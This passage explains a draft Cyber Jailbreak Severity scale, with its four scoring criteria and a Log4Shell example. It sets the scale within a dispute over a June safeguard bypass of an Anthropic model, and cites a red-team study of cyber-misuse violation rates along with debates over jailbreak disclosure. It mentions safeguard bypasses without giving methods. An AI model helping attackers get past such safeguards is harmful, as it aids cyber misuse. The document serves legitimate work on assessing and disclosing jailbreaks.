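Reports differ on the motive. Sacks denied any connection with an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, while Axios describes the episode as part of a longer conflict over what the company's models can do and how people can use them, for attack as well as defence. Kahn cites another Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that choosing Moussouris as a reviewer may have helped provoke the controls, because the administration saw her as a radical Democrat. Amazon's reasons for testing the safeguards were also unclear.

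### A scale for jailbreak severity

Part of the dispute arose because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four criteria.

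| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
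| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block it.

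Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do the same work that the June bypass allowed, so the capability gain would be little or none. Officials were reportedly concerned with whether adversaries could repeat the bypass, which has more to do with ease and discoverability. The two sides could therefore have agreed on what happened and still disagreed about how serious it was. The draft scale favours Anthropic's view, since a technique that anyone can copy still scores CJS-0 if it adds nothing to existing tools.

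Suppose the severity of a jailbreak is measured against what existing tools can do. If another developer then releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the well-protected model count as less severe, even though attackers have gained an ability. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested models on 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave violating answers to 44% of them, while every closed frontier model did so for fewer than 16% and the best two for fewer than 1%. The baseline for severity may therefore depend heavily on the capable model with the weakest safeguards.

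By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

Agreeing on criteria doesn't settle who should apply them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release. A shared scale could make such disputes easier to settle, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model still has an interest in the result.
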